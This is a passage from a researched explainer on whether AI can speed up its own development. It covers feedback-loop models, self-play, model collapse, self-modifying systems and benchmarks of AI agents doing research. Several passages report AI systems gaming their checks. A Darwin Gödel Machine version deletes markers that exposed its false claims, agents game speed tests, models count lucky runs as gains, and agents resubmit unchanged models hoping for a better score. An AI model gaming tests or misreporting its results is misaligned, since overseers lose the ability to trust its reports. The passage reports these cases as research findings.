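The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, already above the threshold.

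The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, the slowest estimate raises the threshold to 42% per point and the fastest lowers it to 7%, below the estimated 9%. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends as much on the rate of algorithmic progress as on the engineers' answers.

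Two members of the team, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration also dates from September 2026, before METR reported in November that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

Even if the total passes 1, it may not stay above 1. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from $100 million to $55 million, but no further improvement can bring it below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost.

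Revenue from AI could have the opposite effect by paying for more chips and data, which would add an economic loop. At 9% per point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so economic loops would have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to work more slowly. The loops could sustain an acceleration, but compute would no longer be fixed, and people would still build most of the data centres.

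### If machines did all the research

In their 2025 study of software progress, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the point when AI has taken over all AI research. A fixed stock of chips can then run more AI researchers as the software becomes more efficient. Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Eth and Davidson's range for the return as 1 to 4, which would mean that fully automated research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, which would put it on the boundary between accelerating and slowing down. An estimate from computer chess is 0.83, which would mean that it slows down.

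Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It uses central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and list several things that could hold research back, including hard-to-automate tasks and shortages of compute.

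### Tasks that still need people

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which tasks are complements, so that doing more of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another. As machines get better at some tasks, the others increasingly limit how fast the economy can grow. Charles Jones calls these limiting tasks weak links, because strengthening the other links doesn't make a chain stronger. According to Tadepalli, this is why the three economists emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

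Tadepalli applies their model to AI research and reaches a less demanding condition. Research can keep accelerating without ever being fully automated, as long as the part that needs people shrinks quickly enough. If every task were strictly necessary, automating 90% of them would make research at most ten times as fast, the same limit as for building robots. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the limit rises to about 370 times at Tadepalli's baseline degree of substitution.

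A fixed stock of chips adds a further condition. As AI takes on more tasks, the same computers have to run all of them, so the software must also become more efficient. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks that AI can do. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the range of values chosen for each input. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

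The second return, 3.45, looks too high. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks vary in length in the same way as the tasks in METR's suite, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that still needs people. The horizon doubled at least four times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview. If the assumption held over that range, AI would have become able to do about 97% of the work that needed people in early 2025. Yet Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision. A company may not hand over every task that AI could do, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the gap reflects what AI still can't do, human work could be a tighter limit than Tadepalli estimates.

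### Researchers without computers

AI researchers, human or artificial, need computers to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the compute for experiments stayed fixed, the effect on research would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. The table shows total research effort relative to its starting level, assuming that both inputs initially matter equally.

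| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a million times as many researchers can only double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by greatly increasing compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. On that estimate, a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

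A realistic experiment may need more compute as AI models grow, so they then replaced a company's total research compute with the number of experiments it could run at the scale of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the true value is 0, extra researchers would add nothing without more compute. An explosion would be possible only if discoveries became easier as algorithms improved, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could already have set one off.

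Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they acknowledge it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the dividing line in their theory.

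The disagreement is over whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the method. An AI that was good at designing such tests would need less compute for each discovery. But some methods that work in small models may fail in large ones, which only a large experiment would reveal.

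Data could become another missing complement. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI can produce its own training material by attempting problems and checking the answers, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory results. Training also takes time, and the longest runs currently last three months or more. If each new system had to finish a three-month run before it could help design the next, there could be at most four generations a year, however many researchers the company had.

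### Self-amplification that nobody notices

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), an improvement in AI spreads somewhat like an infection. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many people each infected person infects in turn. Burtsev's reproduction number measures how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability reproduces itself in the next round of development:

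R = χa/σ

Here a is the boost that a gain in ability could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that gets through testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and the effect of each gain fades. If χ rises to 0.9 because the company gets better at using what its AI produces, R becomes 1.35 and gains amplify themselves, even though the AI is no more intelligent than before.

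The threshold of R = 1 is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derive, but Burtsev also considers how soon anyone would notice that AI had crossed it. In the model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R, so AI can improve rapidly while R is below 1. Self-amplification can also begin long before it has a visible effect. With an R of 1.1 and research at the initial pace in Burtsev's scenarios, the effect of a small gain would take almost 90 years to double, or about 12 years if research were ten times as fast. Neither a steeper curve nor a steady one on METR's chart is therefore enough to establish whether AI has begun to amplify its own progress.

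Burtsev's simulations show that feedback can speed up AI progress even below the threshold. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach general intelligence and 96 years to reach superintelligence, which Burtsev places at 50% and 80% of the way to the limit of current methods. With feedback too weak to bring R up to 1, the times fall to 21 and 74 years. With stronger feedback, R rises slightly above 1 for a while but drops back before AI reaches general intelligence, and the times fall to 13 and 25 years. These times are illustrations, not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and had no direct measurements of a, χ or σ.

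In all the scenarios, R eventually falls towards zero because progress gets harder near the limit, so self-amplification ends unless a breakthrough moves the limit. This is the same pattern of S-curves and breakthroughs that Kurzweil's theory depends on, except that AI might now help find the breakthrough.

Companies also learn from one another, which makes the threshold harder to detect from inside any one company. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each picks up gains from the other with a strength of 0.4. Neither is self-amplifying by itself, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

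## Experiments that take people out of the learning loop

Researchers can also study feedback by building a small system, removing people from part of its training and seeing how far it improves. The best-known early example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had learned partly from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, a method called self-play.

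The program's neural network estimates which moves are promising in a given position and which player will win. Before each move, the program searches through 1,600 simulated continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program then trains the network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner. The improved network makes later searches stronger, and those searches produce better games for further training.

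After three days and 4.9 million training games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version trained for 40 days, and its rating rose steeply at first and then much more slowly. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero, which overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games from those four hours.

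People still supplied the chips, the network's design, the search and training methods, and the rules of the game. The rules were especially valuable because they act as a verifier, a program or rule that decides whether an output is correct or better than the last one. They determine who won every game without error and with almost no computation. Few other activities have such a verifier. The training method stayed the same throughout, so AlphaZero became much better at chess without becoming better at designing learning programs.

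### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can play a similar game by writing problems and then solving them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model does both. For example, it might write a Python program that reverses a list, together with the list 3, 1, 2. Python runs the program to get the output, 2, 1, 3. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from examples. Python checks the answer, and training reinforces the successful attempts.

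The model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and otherwise equals 1 minus its success rate. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. The model therefore learns to write problems that it can only just solve, and they get harder as it improves.

Three models specialised in programming, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Zhao and colleagues' best results were 1.8 points higher than those of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples. But "zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the models had already learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people.

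*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without the Python verifier. It uses two copies of a model, a questioner that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the answers agree with the most common one, and the solver then trains only on problems near that level of agreement.

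This rule finds problems of a useful difficulty, but the solver's most common answer to them is unreliable. If five of ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 20, the solver trains towards 12 even if the correct answer is 15. Huang and colleagues found that the share of training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder.

R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning, but according to *J-Zero* (2026), its performance peaked in the second round and then declined. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, a 7-billion-parameter model's score also fell after the second round, from 0.372 to 0.360. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several other systems whose gains stalled or reversed. One explanation is that the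 problem-writing model learns to exploit its own reward.

Better designs can postpone the plateau. *J-Zero* adds a judge to the questioner and solver, and was still improving in its tenth round, with a total gain of 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead adds a few human-written problems to R-Zero's loop, as examples for the questioner and training material for the solver.

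More data can also help. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to find places in satellite images. On a fixed set of data, the model had nearly stopped improving by the sixth round, but it kept improving when the researchers doubled the accumulated data for each new version. The method could therefore get past the plateau, but doing so took an exponentially growing amount of data.

### When models learn from their own output

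In *AI Models Collapse when Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found a more serious problem. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. The output deteriorated, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data.

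Model collapse begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose that one document in 100 mentions a rare topic, and that each model writes the next model's 100 training documents, mentioning the topic as often on average as its own training documents did. The chance that none of the new documents mentions it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, no later model can learn about the topic. The chance that the topic has disappeared through random sampling alone rises to 53% after two generations and to more than 80% after ten.

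Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add generated text to human text, whereas the collapse experiments mostly replaced the human text with generated text. If the original 100 documents stay in the training data, the rare topic can't disappear. They proved a more general result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The table shows the error caused by noise in the data, relative to the first model's error.

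| Models trained in sequence | Error if new data replace old data | Error if new data are added (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so it adds less error. The second model adds at most 1/4 of the original error, the third 1/9 and the tenth 1/100. However many models follow, the total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. Small language models and image generators also avoided collapse in experiments where the data accumulated.

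Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but to improve by training on its own output, a model also needs something that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. If a model solves a difficult problem in one attempt out of 20, training on all 20 answers mostly teaches it mistakes, while training on only the verified answer teaches it a method that works. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier can make generated data useful. AlphaZero could learn entirely from its own games without collapsing because the rules provided reliable information about who had won.

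In self-play, language models set their own problems. A study that Wen discusses found that this training normally collapses unless the system controls which data enter the training set and keeps its rewards tied to reality.

### How much human text is left

Self-generated data matter more as human text becomes scarce. *Will We Run out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trend at the time continued, the largest training sets would match that stock in size between 2026 and 2032.

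That estimate leaves little room for further exponential growth. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a stock of 300 trillion would allow only three more doublings. The estimate's wide range makes only a modest difference to when the stock would run out, because if training sets doubled every year, a tenfold larger stock would last only 3.3 years longer.

Running out of public human text would not stop training, because developers can reuse text, generate more of it or use other kinds of data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model could do without human text from the beginning. One model searches the outputs of a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation, for data that help another model learn. Neither model trains on natural data, yet predictions of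 natural data improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. The method, which the researchers call a proof of concept, reduces the need for human text but requires more computing power.

### Systems that change themselves

The pseudonymous Chinese writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, points out that R-Zero changes what a model studies but not how it learns. Other systems do change some of the machinery behind their own performance:

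- AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs, including some of the code used to train its own language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve*.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code of a programming agent, meaning the instructions and tools around a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.
- SEAL writes its own training material and then trains on it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Self-Adapting Language Models*.
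- AIDE², from the start-up Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.
- A 27-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3.5 family edits its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

People did different parts of the work in each experiment.

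| System | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The problems, the scoring programs, the language models and the search method |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A first agent, its language model, the programming tests and the rule for choosing which version to modify |
| SEAL | The texts to learn, the test questions and the training algorithm |
| AIDE² | A first agent, a second agent to rewrite it, the language models and the tasks with their hidden scores |
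| Qwen3.5 27B | 3,000 mathematics problems with answers, the editing tools and the final check |

AlphaEvolve comes closest to improving a commercial AI system. Language models propose changes to a program, a scoring program tests them, and the models then build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve made one component of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a feedback loop, though a weak one. If every new version saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 versions. Novikov and colleagues say the gains are moderate and each cycle takes months.

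The Darwin Gödel Machine gives more direct evidence that a system can become better at improving itself. It keeps an archive of agents, chooses one, and has it rewrite its own code after reading records of its failures. The language model inside the agent stays the same. Working versions go into the archive even if they score badly, because their descendants may do better. The best score on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, it reached only 39% in a comparison where the agent proposing the changes was kept fixed. Most of the gain therefore came from repeated search, and self-improvement added the last 11 points.

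SEAL's results divide in a similar way. The model reads a passage, writes study material about it and trains on that material. A second loop rewards the model for material that leads to better test results. Accuracy on questions about passages the model could no longer see rose from 32.7% to 39.7% when it trained on its first attempts at study material, and to 47% after the second loop. Only about half of the gain therefore came from learning to write better material. The gains also don't build up reliably, because learning new passages makes the model forget some of the earlier ones.

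### The agent that rewrote an agent

Weco AI announced AIDE² in July 2026, and Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) called it the first real evidence of self-improving AI. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent. It tested each version on AI research tasks with a fixed budget and kept a rewrite only if the agent's average score on hidden data improved. It kept seven rewrites, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside tests, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of the selection tasks.

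Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next proposal, so the improvements built on one another. But they show no sign of speeding up. Five of the seven came from the first 47 proposals and two from the remaining 52. More importantly, the human-built agent that wrote the proposals did not change during the run. AIDE² was not yet using the research agent it had improved to make further improvements.

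Srikanth and colleagues then tested that missing step. They had the best agent from the first half of the run propose 50 rewrites in each of three runs, and did the same with the human-built agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final score after about 20 proposals instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few for a conclusion, and more would have been too expensive. Weco's scale for self-improvement has a separate level for agents that are better improvers than their predecessors, and the company doesn't claim to have reached it.

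### The model that edited its own weights

Fan and colleagues gave a language model access to its own weights and blocked the usual training methods. In each session, the model could examine its answers to practice problems, write code that changed its weights, and run itself up to 20 times to test the changes. It withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions and submitted one in the other three. The submitted edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%.

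Every session in the paper started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. The chart shows accuracy rising with each session, which looks like accumulating improvement, but three unrelated results would be in increasing order one time in six by chance. The obvious next experiment is to have the edited model edit itself again, which Fan and colleagues leave to future work.

The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of a certain type. Its main visible effect was that fewer answers hit the length limit. The original model often found the right answer and then repeated itself until it reached the limit, so at least part of the gain came from letting it finish problems it could already solve. A related experiment supports this explanation. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at MIT had GPT-6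 Astra edit a small model that often repeated itself, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

The experiment with damaged weights is more impressive. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of the model with random numbers, and the copy could then solve no problems. The original model found the damaged part and restored the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters failed at both tasks and broke themselves when they edited their own weights. Larger models may therefore be better at this work, although Fan and colleagues tested only four sizes of one model family.

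### The limits of checking

All of these systems need a way to tell a good change from a bad one. Results in mathematics and programming are easy to check, which is one reason most of the experiments come from those fields. Der Spiegel (2026) notes that if an AI can't judge whether its own work is good, the loop may stop after the first round.

A test can also reward the wrong thing. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce false claims about the tools it had used, one version deleted the markers that revealed those claims. In AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues measured how often an agent wrote code that ran faster in an isolated test without the same gain in a real program. The first agent did this in 55% of cases, and the final one still did so in 32%. The agents could not see the scores that decided which version survived, which may have helped reduce the rate.

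Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that verification took up 75% to 94% of the cost in a study called *RSI Tax*. Huxiu also describes ELITE, a system that combines promising changes by comparing their code instead of testing every candidate. ELITE raised an agent's score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. People still had to test the final agent to know that it had improved.

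Even a good verifier's acceptances become less reliable when real improvements are rare. Suppose it accepts 90% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. If 10 of every 100 proposals are good, it accepts nine good changes and 4.5 bad ones, so two thirds of the changes it accepts are good. If only one proposal in 100 is good, that share falls to 15%. To restore it to two thirds, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.45% of bad changes, 11 times fewer than before. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance can send the rest of a run in the wrong direction, because every later proposal builds on it.

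## Tests of AI systems as AI researchers

In the self-improvement experiments, people chose the problem and supplied the test for whether a change was an improvement. Research at an AI company also involves finding worthwhile problems and deciding what counts as solving them. Several groups have compared AI with people on parts of this work, including ordinary programming.

### Programmers with and without AI

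*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

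Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and knew their projects unusually well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models or other settings. Their misjudgment is still relevant because estimates of AI's effect on research often rely on engineers' self-reports.

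In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for this reason, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

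If AI shortens eight of a programmer's two-hour tasks by 5% and two by 90%, the average saving is 22%. But if the programmer withholds the two tasks that benefit most, a trial finds a saving of only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a reanalysis that fits this explanation. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The withheld tasks therefore probably had larger gains, but nobody measured them. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026 but can't say by how much.

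### Research with a score

Other tests give AI agents a research problem and a score to improve. METR compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine-learning problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Short tests favored the agents because they found the easy improvements quickly, while people kept finding more.

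The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a comparison over a longer period. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up.

METR (2026) estimated the cost of this progress by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model judge the effort behind each record. Recently, each 1% increase in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost could be much higher, because this estimate excludes the work behind published papers that contributors borrowed from and about 500 hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas.

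METR then had six AI models continue from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. It measured their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more than AI for the same money. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have made training about 4% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again, because the models had counted lucky runs as improvements.

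The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, while the human figure covers only labour. But free experiments would not have changed the result much, because people could have achieved the same improvement as Opus 4.8 for about $3,750, and its horizon could not have exceeded that unless it had found more improvements. The result depends far more on the assumed cost of human work. At $1,000 per 1% improvement, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

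A higher score also isn't always useful progress. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating part of the model once it was very close to the target, which saved time in the contest but would be too brittle to use elsewhere. The maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", but praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own timing records.

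Published solutions can also inflate scores. In trial runs from a much older record, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled improvements that people had made later. METR didn't use those runs as evidence and found no sign of such knowledge in the runs from the 78th record.

### What a short budget misses

METR's study did not include several newer models, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. The AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 models, including some of these, on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs, each with eight chips and some lasting more than a week. The table uses results from the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The percentages show how far each model closed the gap between the starting program's 3,290 steps and a claimed human record of 2,600.

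| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed | Best result (steps) | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 27% | 2.0 |

Claude Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished well behind it. A one-day test would therefore have understated what most of these models could do and ranked some of them wrongly. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI reports using a NanoGPT test that gives the model a single chip for less than a day. The final results aren't a strict ranking, because the runs differed in length and the table shows each model's best run.

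AI systems have held the record in this version of the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May two agents, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps. The better result was 2,930 steps, a 2% improvement, and together the agents used about 14,000 chip-hours. The later human claim of 2,600 steps is lower than any of the 18 models' results. Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the larger test, adds that the leading models mostly found known techniques.

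### Agents that correct other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a problem closer to the work of AI companies. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each of ten such failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

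The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

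The researchers, however, could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest score favours methods that got lucky. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

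Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so the comparison tested only whether the agents needed advice about methods. The team detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The score covers only ten failures, which people had chosen to measure.

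### Research without a score

When a benchmark provides a score, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever raises it. In open-ended research, someone has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognise when a result is wrong or an approach has failed. Whoever builds a benchmark has already done much of this work, so success on it can overstate how much of the research process AI could take over.

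The value of an idea is hard to judge before anyone tries it. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in one study rated a language model's research ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas. The advantage disappeared when experts carried out both sets of ideas.

One way to test whether AI systems can do open-ended research is to submit papers they write to conferences, and a few such papers have been accepted. But when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

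Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked researchers with unpublished NeurIPS submissions to give their own questions to an AI agent and grade the papers it wrote. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

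The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the agent software. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents then gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the researchers later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have saved the papers.

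Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose a possible bias: some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

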